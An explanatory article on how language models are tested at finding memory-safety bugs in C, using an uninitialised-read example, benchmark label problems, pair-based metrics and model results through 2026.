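# Using language models to find memory-safety bugs in C, and how the prompt and the answer format change the verdict

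## Memory-safety bugs in C and the question put to the model

A memory-safety bug is a mistake that lets a program access memory incorrectly, for example by reading or writing past the end of an array, using a pointer to memory it has already freed, or reading a variable before it has been given a value. Programs written in C are unusually prone to such bugs, and C underlies operating systems, web servers, media players and many small devices. For decades, programmers have looked for these bugs with compilers, analysers and test tools. Since about 2020, researchers have also tried large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text and code to produce text in reply to text. They show the model a C function and ask for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the function contains a bug.

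### Why C allows them

C gives a program nearly direct access to memory. A pointer is a variable that holds an address, and the program can read or write at whatever address it holds. An array carries no record of its length at run time, so `a[12]` compiles and runs even when `a` has ten elements; the processor accesses the memory where a thirteenth element would be. A program can also request blocks of memory from a pool called the heap and return them by calling `free`, but any pointer to a freed block still holds the block's address.

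Local variables usually live on the stack, a region of memory that successive functions reuse. C does not clear this memory between uses. MITRE's *CWE-457* is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public numbered list of types of software flaw. It describes how a stack variable starts out holding data left over from before the function began, which an attacker can sometimes control or read.

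Other languages close these gaps with checks. Java stops a program that indexes past the end of an array, and its compiler rejects a method that reads a local variable before assigning to it. The C standard mostly classes such accesses as undefined behaviour, so it places no requirement on what the program does next. The program may crash, continue with a wrong number, or work on the developer's machine for years. Compilers may also assume that undefined behaviour never happens when optimising, so the same source can misbehave at one optimisation setting and not at another.

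Six classes of bug account for most of what follows from this.

| Bug | Number | What the program does | Smallest case in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | CWE-125 | Reads before the start or past the end of an array or block, which can leak neighbouring data | `int a[10]; x = a[10];` |
| Out-of-bounds write | CWE-787 | Writes there, overwriting whatever the neighbouring memory holds | `int a[10]; a[10] = x;` |
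| Use-after-free | CWE-416 | Uses a heap block after giving it back, when other data may occupy it | `free(p); x = *p;` |
| Double free | CWE-415 | Gives the same block back twice, which can corrupt the heap's own records | `free(p); free(p);` |
| Null dereference | CWE-476 | Follows a pointer that holds null, the value for "points nowhere"; usually a crash | `p = NULL; x = *p;` |
| Uninitialised read | CWE-457 | Uses a variable or piece of memory before storing a value in it | `int x; y = x + 1;` |

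An uninitialised read can have serious consequences even though the program touches only memory that belongs to it. MITRE lists crashes, altered control flow and, where an attacker can plant the leftover value in advance, execution of the attacker's code. In one of its real cases, a program called the library function `sscanf` to check that a user and group existed. The program ignored the return value of `sscanf`, tested a variable that the call had not filled, and gave an unauthorised caller access to a privileged operation.

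### A function and its patched twin

The function below is a smaller example of the same weakness. It maps a temperature to a fan speed percentage. The original is on the left and a repaired version is on the right.

```c
/* original */                      /* patched */
int fan_speed(int channel)          int fan_speed(int channel)
{                                   {
    int temp;                           int temp;

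    read_sensor(channel, &temp);        if (read_sensor(channel, &temp) != 0)


return 100;
    if (temp > 70)                      if (temp > 70)
        return 100;                         return 100;
    return 40;                          return 40;
}                                   }
```

The helper `read_sensor` receives `&temp`, the address of `temp`, so that it can store a reading there. It returns 0 on success and a nonzero number on failure, but the original function ignores this return value. If the helper fails before storing anything, the comparison `temp > 70` uses an uninitialized value, and the fan may idle while the machine overheats. The patched version checks the return value and runs the fan at full speed when there is no reading. The two versions are a vulnerable/patched pair, meaning the same function before and after the fix. Their text is nearly identical, but a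 model should report the bug only in the original.

The two versions call for opposite answers if `read_sensor` behaves as just described, but neither shows that it does. Here are two helpers that would both fit.

```c
/* Helper A: can fail without writing */
int read_sensor(int channel, int *value)
{
    if (channel < 0 || channel > 7)
        return -1;
    *value = readings[channel];
    return 0;
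}

/* Helper B: always writes */
int read_sensor(int channel, int *value)
{
    *value = 0;
    if (channel < 0 || channel > 7)
        return -1;
    *value = readings[channel];
    return 0;
}
```

The original `fan_speed` contains an uninitialised read with helper A but not with helper B. With helper B, a failed reading looks like zero degrees and the fan idles, but this is a different fault, so the correct verdict on CWE-457 is "no". The running example assumes helper A, which makes "yes" correct for the original and "no" correct for the patched version. A person or model that sees only `fan_speed` has to infer which helper is in use.

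The return-code check in the patched version also depends on the helper, because it protects `temp` only if a return value of 0 means that the helper stored something. The C coding rules published by the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University include an example of a helper that doesn't always store a value. The helper, `set_flag`, stores 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, but its programmer forgot zero. For zero it stores nothing, and it has no return code to report the omission. A check can also test for the wrong thing, so the presence of an `if` after the call is weak evidence that the variable was set. In an example that MITRE gives under the neighbouring entry CWE-456, a function uses `sscanf` to read two integers and stops only if the call reports the end of the input. The input `123:` supplies one integer, so the check passes and the second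 variable remains uninitialized.

The answer also depends on the callers of `fan_speed`. If every caller in the program passes a channel from 0 to 7, helper A never fails and the bad path never runs. The GCC manual's *Options to Request or Suppress Warnings* describes the same difficulty with a `switch` statement that sets `x` when `y` is 1, 2 or 3 and does nothing otherwise. `x` can go unset only if `y` can have another value, and the function alone doesn't show whether it can. A question about `fan_speed` therefore has to specify whether it covers any arguments the function's type allows or only those this program passes.

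What counts as a use is open to some dispute. In *uninitialized variables bugs* (2022), a post to the kernel mailing list, Linux kernel developer Dan Carpenter gives an example similar to the running one. The code calls `read(&val)`, copies `val` into the caller's memory whether or not the call succeeded, and returns the error code. Carpenter calls this harmless, presumably because a caller that sees the error will ignore the copied value, but it is still an uninitialised read under the strict definition. `fan_speed` avoids the ambiguity because it makes a decision based on the uninitialised value and returns nothing that could warn its caller.

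Some functions show enough to justify a "yes" even without the helper's code. López-Ibáñez (2021) gives an example in *missing uninitialized warning (address taken, VOP)*, a comment on a GCC compiler bug report. The function passes `&b` to a helper only if some condition holds, but returns `b` either way. When the condition is false, the helper never runs, so `b` is uninitialized whatever the helper's code does.

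### What the older tools make of it

Compiler warnings are the easiest check to run, but compilers usually give none for `fan_speed`. GCC's `-Wmaybe-uninitialized` warns about variables that are set on some paths through a function but not on others. But once a function passes a variable's address to another function, GCC treats the called function as having initialised the variable. López-Ibáñez defends this as a reasonable assumption when the called function's code is not available to the compiler. *taking address of a var causes missing uninitialized warning* (Sebor, 2020) reported that GCC 11 added a warning for one related case, in which a program passes the address of an unset variable to a parameter whose `const` keyword indicates that the function will not modify the variable. The parameter of `read_sensor` lacks this keyword, so the new warning does not apply.

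Clang, the other widely used C compiler, makes the same assumption for the simpler reason that its warnings don't take into account code outside the function being checked. Nathan Chancellor, who reviews Clang's warnings for the Linux kernel, replied to Carpenter that Clang assumes `read(&val)` sets `val`. This makes Clang miss some bugs, but it also keeps false alarms to a rate that Chancellor put at almost zero. The design looks worse from a security perspective, and SEI warns that compilers frequently miss the resulting faults.

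GCC's result can change if the compiler can see the helper's code. In the discussion under Blake (2013), *-Wuninitialized is useless for a variable whose address is later taken*, the GCC developer Jakub Jelinek explained that the warning works on variables that the compiler can track as a series of single assignments, but not on variables that must be stored in memory. If helper A is in the same file, optimisation may copy its body into `fan_speed`, after which `temp` no longer needs an address and a warning becomes possible. The warning is not guaranteed, because optimisation can also use the undefined behaviour to remove the code that would have triggered it. The GCC manual acknowledges that bugs can be missed this way.

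Another warning, `-Wunused-result`, targets the bug's cause. It flags a caller that discards a return value, but only if the called function is marked as one whose result must be used. Marking `read_sensor` this way would make the compiler flag the original `fan_speed`. Kernel developers often leave the mark off. *Initialization of unused function parameters* (Desaulniers, 2022) describes reports of this combination: a helper that sets its output only sometimes, a caller that ignores the return code, and no mark on the helper. Desaulniers proposed a further annotation that would require a helper to store a value on every path. The compiler would then warn about helper A but not helper B.

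Static analysers also work on source code without running it, but they spend more time and follow paths from one function into another. LLVM's *Available Checkers* includes a check for operators applied to garbage values, and `temp > 70` is one such operation. Given helper A, an analyser can follow the path where the channel is out of range, find that nothing wrote to `*value`, and report the comparison. To do this it needs the helper's code, which may not be available to it. According to LLVM's *Cross Translation Unit (CTU) Analysis*, analysis normally covers only one source file and the headers it includes, and following a call into another file takes extra configuration. GCC's analyser also follows paths between functions, but it can both miss bugs and raise false alarms, according to GCC's *Options That Control Static Analysis*.

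When a tool can't see the helper's code, it has to fall back on a default. Polyspace, a commercial analyser, does not flag the passing of a pointer to an unset variable unless the user extends the checker, as MathWorks' *Non-initialized variable* explains. By contrast, Carpenter writes that the check in Smatch, an analyser that kernel developers run, is deliberately stricter than GCC's and accepts false alarms in order to find more bugs. Most of those false alarms occur because Smatch allows for a loop body never running when the programmer knows that it always does. Arnd Bergmann, another kernel developer in the exchange, pointed out that no compiler can get every such case right, since that would require solving the halting problem, which no general procedure can do.

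Fuzzers and sanitizers run the program instead of predicting its behaviour. A fuzzer feeds it large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. This alone would miss the bug in `fan_speed`, because comparing an uninitialised value does not crash the program; the function still returns 100 or 40. Catching the bug also requires a sanitizer, a compiler feature that makes a running program report memory errors as they happen. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* detects out-of-bounds accesses, use-after-free and double free, and slows the program about twofold, but it does not detect uninitialised reads. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* detects those, and its manual page gives a typical slowdown of three times. The page lists a conditional branch on an uninitialised value, such as `if (temp > 70)`, among the events that trigger a report.

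MemorySanitizer would therefore catch the original `fan_speed` if `read_sensor` fails during the run. With helper A, this is easy to trigger by using channel 9. If the helper failed only when a hardware sensor was disconnected, a fuzzer might run for weeks without triggering the failure. According to LLVM, the whole program, including its libraries, must also be compiled with the sanitizer's instrumentation to avoid false reports. This is hard for many projects and impossible for someone who has only a fragment of the source code.

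A language model can check code without compiling or running it, and it has no fixed rule for helper functions whose code it cannot see. Its verdict on `fan_speed` presumably draws on the many functions with names like `read_sensor` in its training text, and on what those functions usually did when they failed. This can supply information that a compiler ignores, but it also makes the verdict sensitive to things irrelevant to the bug, such as the wording of the question.

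### What goes into a query

A prompt is the text a person sends to a model. It usually contains an instruction that sets the task, a question, the code, and the required answer format. Many systems let the user put the general instruction in a separate field, called the system prompt, and the rest in the user prompt. A prompt can also include solved examples, each a function with its correct verdict, which make it few-shot rather than zero-shot. It can also ask for reasoning, often with just "Let's think step by step", which leads the model to write a chain-of-thought, or reasoning that comes before the verdict.

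Researchers commonly put the question to a model in three forms. They ask whether the code is vulnerable at all, whether it contains a specific type of bug, such as CWE-457, or which type it contains, sometimes with a list to choose from. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) sorted 227 studies from January 2020 to June 2025 by the form of question, counting a study more than once if it used several. They found that 156 studies asked whether the code was vulnerable, 90 asked which type of bug it contained, and 27 asked about a specific type.

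The imbalance is unfortunate for anyone who wants to audit code for one kind of bug. A "yes" to the general question may refer to a different flaw from the one recorded in the test set, but a scorer that checks only for "yes" will still count it as correct. With helper B, for example, a model could reasonably call `fan_speed` faulty because it mistakes a failed reading for zero degrees. That answer is wrong only if the model was asked the specific question. However, an auditor has to ask a separate specific question for each class of bug, and can't use these questions to find a flaw that nobody thought to name.

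Here is a complete zero-shot prompt that puts the specific question to a model about the original function.

```text
You are reviewing C code for memory-safety bugs.

Does the function fan_speed contain a use of an uninitialised
variable (CWE-457)? Count it as one if, for some value of the
argument, the function uses a variable before the program has
stored a value in it.

int read_sensor(int channel, int *value);

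int fan_speed(int channel)
{
    int temp;

    read_sensor(channel, &temp);
    if (temp > 70)
        return 100;
    return 40;
}

Answer with one word: Yes or No.
```

The first line is the instruction. The question names the bug, gives its number and defines it, and the words "for some value of the argument" mean that the function is judged on its own. The code includes the declaration of `read_sensor`, which shows its types but not what happens when it fails. The last line fixes the answer format. To test the patched version, the user swaps in the other function body and changes nothing else, so any difference between the two verdicts comes from the code or from the random variation many models show when given the same prompt twice.

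Each part of this prompt could have been written differently. Kaniewski and colleagues found studies that replaced "vulnerable" with "buggy" or "insecure", added a description of the weakness, or told the model to act as a vulnerability detection system. The one-word answer format is also a choice, and it matters here. An expert shown this code might well reply that it depends on `read_sensor`, but the format doesn't allow that answer, so the model has to choose one of the two labels even when it cannot tell which is correct.

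### Counting right and wrong verdicts

When it is known whether a function contains the bug, a verdict on it is one of four kinds. A "yes" is a true positive if the function contains the bug and a false positive if it does not. A "no" is a true negative if the function does not contain the bug and a false negative if it does. With the prompt above, "yes" for the patched `fan_speed` would be a false positive, and "no" for the original would be a false negative.

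Suppose that someone puts such a prompt to a model for 200 functions, of which 40 contain an uninitialised read. The counts are invented.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function contains the bug | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Function does not | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Total | 62 | 138 | 200 |

Recall is the share of buggy functions that get a "yes", here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe functions that get a "yes", here 32 of 160, or 20%. A function counts as safe if it lacks the bug in question, even if it has other faults. Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are right, here 30 of 62, or about 48%. People who have to read through the reports will notice this figure. The base rate is the share of all functions examined that contain the bug, here 40 of 200, or 20%.

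Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a program that answered "yes" for every function would score 100% on both. If a change in the prompt's wording raises both figures, it may only have strengthened the model's response bias, which is its tendency to give one answer regardless of the code.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also misleading here. The model in the table is right on 158 of 200 functions, or 79%. A program that always answered "no" would be right on 160, or 80%, but would never find a bug.

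## Testing a model on functions whose answer is known

To score a model's verdicts, researchers must first know which functions contain a bug. Security experts can work this out by reading the code, but that is slow and a test needs hundreds of functions. Most researchers instead use bugs that programmers have already found and fixed.

### Labels from security fixes

Open-source projects store each change to their code as a commit. A reported security flaw usually gets an entry in the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which numbers individual flaws in particular programs. Many CVE entries link to the commit that fixed the flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers use these links to build large test sets. A script collects the fixing commits and labels the old version of every function they changed as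 vulnerable. It labels the new versions, and the functions the commits didn't change, as safe.

This works for `fan_speed` if the commit contains only the repair. But if the programmer also tidied the spacing in a neighbouring function, `log_temperature`, in the same commit, the script labels the old `log_temperature` as vulnerable although nothing was wrong with it. The test then counts the model's correct "no" as a false negative.

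Ding and colleagues measured how often such errors occur. They drew 50 functions labelled vulnerable from a test set and read each one with its commit message, its CVE entry and any developer discussion. For most sets, three people voted on whether each function was vulnerable. For four sets, they took the figures from an earlier study. They also checked how many vulnerable functions in the test part of a set had an exact copy in the training part.

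| Test set | Who or what assigned the labels | "Vulnerable" labels that are right | Test functions with a copy in the training part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE (Devign) | People judged the commits, a script labelled the functions | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | Script | 25% | 12.7% |
| VulnPatchPairs | Taken over from CodeXGLUE | 36% | – |
| CrossVul | Script | 47.8% | – |
| CVEFixes | Script | 51.7% | 18.9% |
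| DiverseVul | Script | 60% | 3.3% |
| SVEN | People | 94% | – |
| PrimeVul | Stricter script | 86% or 92%, depending on the rule | 0% |

Some wrong labels came from flaws spread over several functions, so no single function was at fault. Others came from functions that programmers had changed only to keep them consistent with the fix, or for unrelated reasons.

Labels this inaccurate can give a higher score to a model that predicts the labels than to one that finds the bugs. If only a quarter of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are right, a perfect detector would answer "yes" to only a quarter of those functions, and its measured recall would be 25%. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure (twice their product divided by their sum). The perfect detector's F1 on BigVul could not exceed 40%. StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters (numbers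 set during training), scored 68%, so it must have learned largely to predict the labels rather than find the bugs.

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to fix this problem. Its labeling script relies on commits that changed only one function and on experts' descriptions in CVE entries. The dataset contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. StarCoder2's F1 score fell to 3% on this dataset.

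A vulnerable function can be labelled with the wrong bug type. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) manually labelled 281 samples from PrimeVul and two similar datasets, and found that about 30% of the original CWE numbers were wrong. A common error was to name a symptom instead of its cause. A tester who asks a model about uninitialised reads in functions marked CWE-457 will therefore sometimes ask about a bug that isn't there.

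Running the program gives stronger evidence of a bug than reading a commit. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, assembled 5,705 C and C++ functions with their repaired versions. For 1,541 of them, someone had reproduced the bug by running the code, and Cichoń and Dmitruk reproduced 133 of these themselves with a sanitizer. But this method favours bugs that a test input can trigger.

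### Code the model has seen, and bugs written for the test

A model can also give the right answer because it has memorized it. Duplicate functions make this easy, and they are hard to remove. DiverseVul checked for duplicates, but its check treated two copies with different spacing as different functions. PrimeVul's script removes spacing before comparing functions, and it puts older functions in the training set and newer ones in the test set.

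The test functions may already be in a general-purpose model's training text, which contains a great deal of public code and which many developers no longer describe. In *Chasing Shadows*, a 2026 review of errors in security research on language models, Evertz, Risse and colleagues simulated this problem with a small code model. Adding a fifth of the test functions to its training data raised its F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more raised it further, almost linearly.

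To keep the answer out of the training data, evaluators usually test only on flaws reported after that data ends. The model may still have seen the code, since a buggy function may have been in a public repository for years before anyone fixed it.

Researchers can avoid both wrong labels and labels the model has memorized by writing the buggy code themselves. Collections such as Juliet and SARD consist largely of small programs made to contain a known flaw. Real code is longer and messier. *SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) found that over 80% of its samples from real projects had at least 100 lines, while SARD's were simpler. *SECVULEVAL* (Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and found that they tended to miss bugs in longer functions. Depending on the model, the median function was 14 to 33 lines long when the model found the bug and 64 to 71 lines long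 when it didn't. `fan_speed` is an easy case because it has only about ten lines.

### Four outcomes for a pair

Even with correct labels and unseen code, a model can score well without finding the bug. A function that copies network packets into a buffer is more likely to be faulty than one that returns a constant, so a model can do better than chance by flagging whatever looks risky. Testing on a vulnerable/patched pair removes this advantage, because both versions look equally risky. The fix also shows which lines matter. Each pair has four possible outcomes, shown here for `fan_speed` with helper A.

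| Verdict on the original | Verdict on the patched version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Pair right |
| Yes | Yes | Both flagged |
| No | No | Both cleared |
| No | Yes | Reversed |

When each vulnerable function is paired with its patched version, a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50%. Its F1 is 0.67, which looks respectable, because it catches every bug and half of its "yes" verdicts are right. But it gets no pair right, because it also answers "yes" for every patched function.

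Cichoń and Dmitruk generalise this to a model that ignores the code and answers "yes" with a fixed probability *p*. It flags both versions in *p*² of the pairs and clears both in (1 − *p*)². It gets *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right and reverses just as many. At *p* = 0.5 it gets a quarter of the pairs right, so a raw count of right pairs can make a guessing model look better than it is. Subtracting the number of reversed pairs from the number of right ones corrects for this, and the fixed-probability model then scores zero for any *p*.

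The difference between the shares of pairs right and pairs reversed can also be calculated from recall and the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of pairs the model gets right plus the share where it flags both versions. The false-positive rate is the share it reverses plus the share where it flags both. The difference therefore equals recall minus the false-positive rate. On a set made up entirely of pairs, it also equals twice the accuracy minus one, so accuracy is a fairer measure there than on the earlier, lopsided set of 200 functions. At 60% accuracy, right pairs outnumber reversed ones by 20 in every 100.

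Pairs come mostly from the same commits as other labels, so their quality and mix of bugs vary in the same way. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses 187 pairs from PrimeVul, including 46 out-of-bounds writes, 32 null dereferences and 28 out-of-bounds reads. Uninitialised reads are far rarer, so a model's average over such a set is weak evidence of how well it finds them.

### What models could do up to 2025

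SecLLMHolmes, which Ullah and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test of this kind, with 228 hand-picked code samples covering eight types of bug. PrimeVul followed in 2024 with many more pairs. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on these pairs, even when it wrote out its reasoning first.

In 2025 Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Their SecureMind set had 1,078 samples, 934 of them in C or C++. Half the samples were safe, and all dated from after the models' training data ended. When asked simply whether the code contained a memory-related bug, DeepSeek-R1 was right 52.0% of the time.

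Across the models, scores were best for double free (65% precision, 50% recall) and worst for buffer overflow (34% for both). Wang and colleagues suggest that two calls to `free` make a clear pattern, while an overflow often depends on user input and indirect memory access. That explains a weak score, but not one this low. If half the samples of each type were safe code, the false-positive rate for buffer overflow was 66%, and the models would have done better by reversing every answer. Faulty labels may have contributed. For the set's 64 samples of uninitialised pointers, a bug closely related to CWE-457, only 15% of the models' explanations matched the recorded cause, the lowest share of any type.

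Edits that left the bug in place could change the verdict. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly reported a use-after-free but missed it after Wang and colleagues inserted a new line. Misleading function names lowered precision by 5 to 10%. These results suggest that the models' verdicts depended partly on how the code looked.

The same study compared GPT-4o with CodeQL, a static analyser, on 76 recent Linux kernel flaws. GPT-4o found 41 and CodeQL found 6. These counts measure only recall, and there is no false-positive rate to go with them.

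In SecVulEval, Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on 300 C and C++ functions, 120 of them vulnerable. Several copies of each model worked together as planner, detector and checker. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best F1, at 54%, but answering "yes" to every function would have scored 57%. Claude's recall was 76% and its precision 42%, so it answered "yes" for about 69% of the safe functions. When a "yes" counted only if the model also pointed to the faulty statement and explained it correctly, Claude's F1 fell to 24%.

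By October 2025 the best models did clearly better on single functions. *TREAT* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 judged 69.5% of single PrimeVul functions correctly. In the same study, some models usually gave both versions in a pair the same verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both in 72% of pairs, and Qwen2.5 72B cleared both in 81%.

### Models of 2026 on pairs

In September 2026 Cichoń and Dmitruk published a larger comparison of models on pairs. They gave every model the same prompt, which asked whether a function was vulnerable without naming a type of bug. Because answers can change from run to run, they asked three times about each version and took the majority verdict. The table shows results for four of the models on 1,000 pairs. The accuracy follows from the pair outcomes by the rule above.

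| Model | Pair right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 0.67 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 0.63 | 58% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 0.59 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0.67 | 55% |

GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher F1 than the other three models but got the fewest pairs right. A model that always answered "yes" would get the same F1, and GPT-5.2 nearly did that. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 was strongly correlated with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86) and nearly unrelated to the share it got right (0.16).

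Qwen3 8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Opus 4.8 but also reversed nearly six times as many, as you would expect from a model that guesses more. When Opus gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right about nine times in ten, but in 80% of the pairs it gave both versions the same verdict. Of the 68 models in the whole study, 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have if their two answers were independent.

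On 200 PrimeVul pairs, Opus 4.8 got 9% right, GPT-5.2 got 8% and Grok 4.3 got 18%. These scores look no better than the chance-level results of 2024, and random guessing would have scored higher than all three. The low number of reversals in the larger set suggests that the models have a real but weak ability to recognize the fix, masked by a strong tendency to give both functions in a pair the same answer.

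A "yes" to an open question like this one might refer to some other flaw, which a patched function can still contain. Hu, Ahir and colleagues partly checked for this in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (October 2026) by recording whether the models named the right type of bug. They reported results on all 64 use-after-free pairs in SVEN, the set with the best labels in the earlier table. They mainly studied the reasoning that the models wrote before each verdict, but they also published the scores. The recall column is derived from the other figures.

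| Model | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Both versions flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 49% | 44% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 33% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 46% | 42% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 74% | 58% | 66% |

Half of the functions are buggy and half are safe, so GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy is the average of its recall and the share of safe functions it labels safe.

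- Share of safe functions cleared: 100% − 38% = 62%.
- Accuracy: (recall + 62%) / 2 = 59%.
- Recall: 2 × 59% − 62% = 56%.

The published figures are rounded, so the result could be off by a point or two. The pair outcomes can also be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged the buggy version in 56% of pairs and both versions in 33%, so it correctly flagged only the buggy version in 23%. Similarly, it flagged only the other version in 5% and neither version in 39%.

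GPT-5.5 found 69% of the bugs and GPT-5.6 Sol found 56%, but GPT-5.5 also flagged more of the safe functions, 49% against 38%. These gaps nearly cancel, so although the newer GPT-5.6 Sol answered "yes" less often, on this evidence it was no better at telling the versions apart. With 64 pairs, chance alone can move an accuracy by about six points either way, so the test doesn't show a difference between the three leading models. All three did better than guessing, but Gemma 4 26B, the smallest of the four, did not. It reversed about twice as many pairs as it got right.

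Hu and colleagues also found that the models correctly identified the type of bug in only 3 to 16% of cases. Many of the "yes" verdicts counted as right in the table were therefore about something other than the use-after-free. This weakens the objection that the models were marked wrong for finding other real flaws in the patched versions, because they were also marked right for reporting the wrong flaw in the buggy ones.

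Stronger models have come out since GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5, and these scores do not apply to them. The scores also come from models judging a piece of code in one reply, without tools.

### Equal accuracy, opposite habits

A model can favour one answer so strongly that its accuracy is almost no guide to how it behaves. The clearest evidence comes from CWE-Trace, which Zibaeirad and Vieira published in June 2026. It contains 417 Linux kernel flaws, each as a pair of vulnerable and patched code. Two reviewers checked every sample by hand, removed changes unrelated to security, and kept interacting functions together where a flaw involved more than one. CWE-Trace splits the pairs by date, with 314 from 2024 or earlier and 103 from 2025, so that a model that had only memorised old fixes would do worse on the later group.

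The eight models in the main comparison were small or old by the standards of 2026. Six were open models with four to eight billion parameters, including a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 that is far smaller than the full model. The other two were Qwen3-Coder 30B and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025.

Zibaeirad and Vieira measure a model's leaning with a directional failure index:

index = TP / (TP + FN) − TN / (TN + FP)

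TP, FN, TN and FP are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives. The first fraction is recall, and the second is the share of safe functions that the model correctly labels safe. A model that always answers "yes" scores +100 percentage points, and one that always answers "no" scores −100. A score of zero means only that the model has the same error rate on vulnerable and safe functions, so answering by coin flip would also score zero on average.

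The table applies the formula to the older flaws, for the question whether the code is vulnerable at all.

| Model | Recall | Safe functions cleared | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 96.1% | 4.5% | 50.3% | +91.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.2% | 10.5% | 49.4% | +77.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 84.4% | 16.6% | 50.5% | +67.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 75.9% | 21.2% | 48.6% | +54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 68.2% | 49.7% | −37.0 |
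| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 93.6% | 49.7% | −87.9 |

Recall ranges from 96% to 6%, while accuracy stays within two points of 50%. The remaining two models, StarCoder2 7B and Qwen3 4B, scored lower because they often gave no verdict. The published index also averages in questions that name the bug type, and is +94.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and −85.5 for GPT-4.1-mini. Averaged the same way, CodeLlama had the highest accuracy, 52.1% over both periods.

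DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini would fail an auditor in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 flagged nearly every function and cleared only 4.5% of the patched versions, so its "yes" would add almost nothing to the list of functions the auditor started with. GPT-4.1-mini flagged only 5.7% of the buggy versions, and an auditor could mistake its lack of reports for evidence that the code is safe. To get a pair right, a model must flag the buggy version and clear the patched one, so DeepSeek-R1 got at most 4.5% of pairs right and GPT-4.1-mini at most 5.7%.

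On the flaws from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 still flagged most of the buggy versions (91.3%) and GPT-4.1-mini still flagged few (4.8%), and both stayed within a point of 50% accuracy. Llama 3.1 did best, at 56.3%, but with 103 pairs that could be luck. So there is no sign that these models had relied on remembered fixes. But models that score at chance on the old flaws cannot have gained much from memory, though a stronger model might.

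### Why published scores range from near perfect to near chance

Near-perfect accuracy is easiest to reach on a test set in which almost every function is safe. On the full PrimeVul dataset, a program that always answered "no" would be right 97% of the time. On a test that pairs each vulnerable function with a safe one, the same program would score 50% and would never get both functions in a pair right.

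A model trained on one part of a collection and tested on another can also score high without learning to recognize bugs. Buggy and safe functions from the same source may differ in length, style or vocabulary, and the model can learn those differences instead. Evertz and colleagues describe detectors that kept top benchmark scores after researchers removed the structure of the code, but could not tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. Any leaked answers or short invented programs in the test set raise the score further.

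Scores near chance need the same scrutiny, because a test can also give a good model a low score. If only 36% of the labels in VulnPatchPairs are right, a perfect model would be marked right on about 36% of the pairs. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 scored 8 to 15% on that set, so bad labels account for part of the shortfall. Bad labels cannot account for much of the shortfall on PrimeVul, where about 90% of the labels are right and the same models scored 8 to 18%.

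Cichoń and Dmitruk tested whether the functions lack the information needed for a verdict. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers that each of six small open models computes internally while reading a function. The probe ranked the two versions in each pair by how vulnerable they looked. It put the buggy version first in 78% of pairs whose versions were equally long. The models' own verdicts, treated as rankings over the full set of pairs, scored only 50 to 57%. So the models' internal numbers reflect a difference between the versions that their verdicts don't.

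However, ranking two versions is easier than judging one alone, and the probe's signal followed the code that a fix adds. The probe may have learned that functions with more checks tend to be the repaired ones, which is often true but doesn't show that a bug is gone. The check added to `fan_speed` protects `temp` only if a return value of 0 from `read_sensor` guarantees that it stored a reading, and neither version of `fan_speed` shows whether it does.

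## Showing enough code to settle whether a variable is initialised

Whether `fan_speed` is safe depends on the helper function it uses to set `temp`. Helper A stores a value only on some paths, while helper B always does. The repair also fails with a third version of the helper.

```c
/* Helper C: can report success without writing */
int read_sensor(int channel, int *value)
{
    if (channel < 0 || channel > 7)
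        return -1;
    if (connected[channel])
        *value = readings[channel];
    return 0;
}
```

When the sensor is disconnected, helper C stores nothing but still returns 0. The patched `fan_speed` treats 0 as meaning that a reading was stored, so it compares an uninitialised value.

| Helper | When `temp` stays unset | Correct verdict on the original | Correct verdict on the patched version |
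|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bad channel (returns −1) | Yes | No |
| B | Never | No | No |
| C | Bad channel (returns −1) or disconnected sensor (returns 0) | Yes | Yes |

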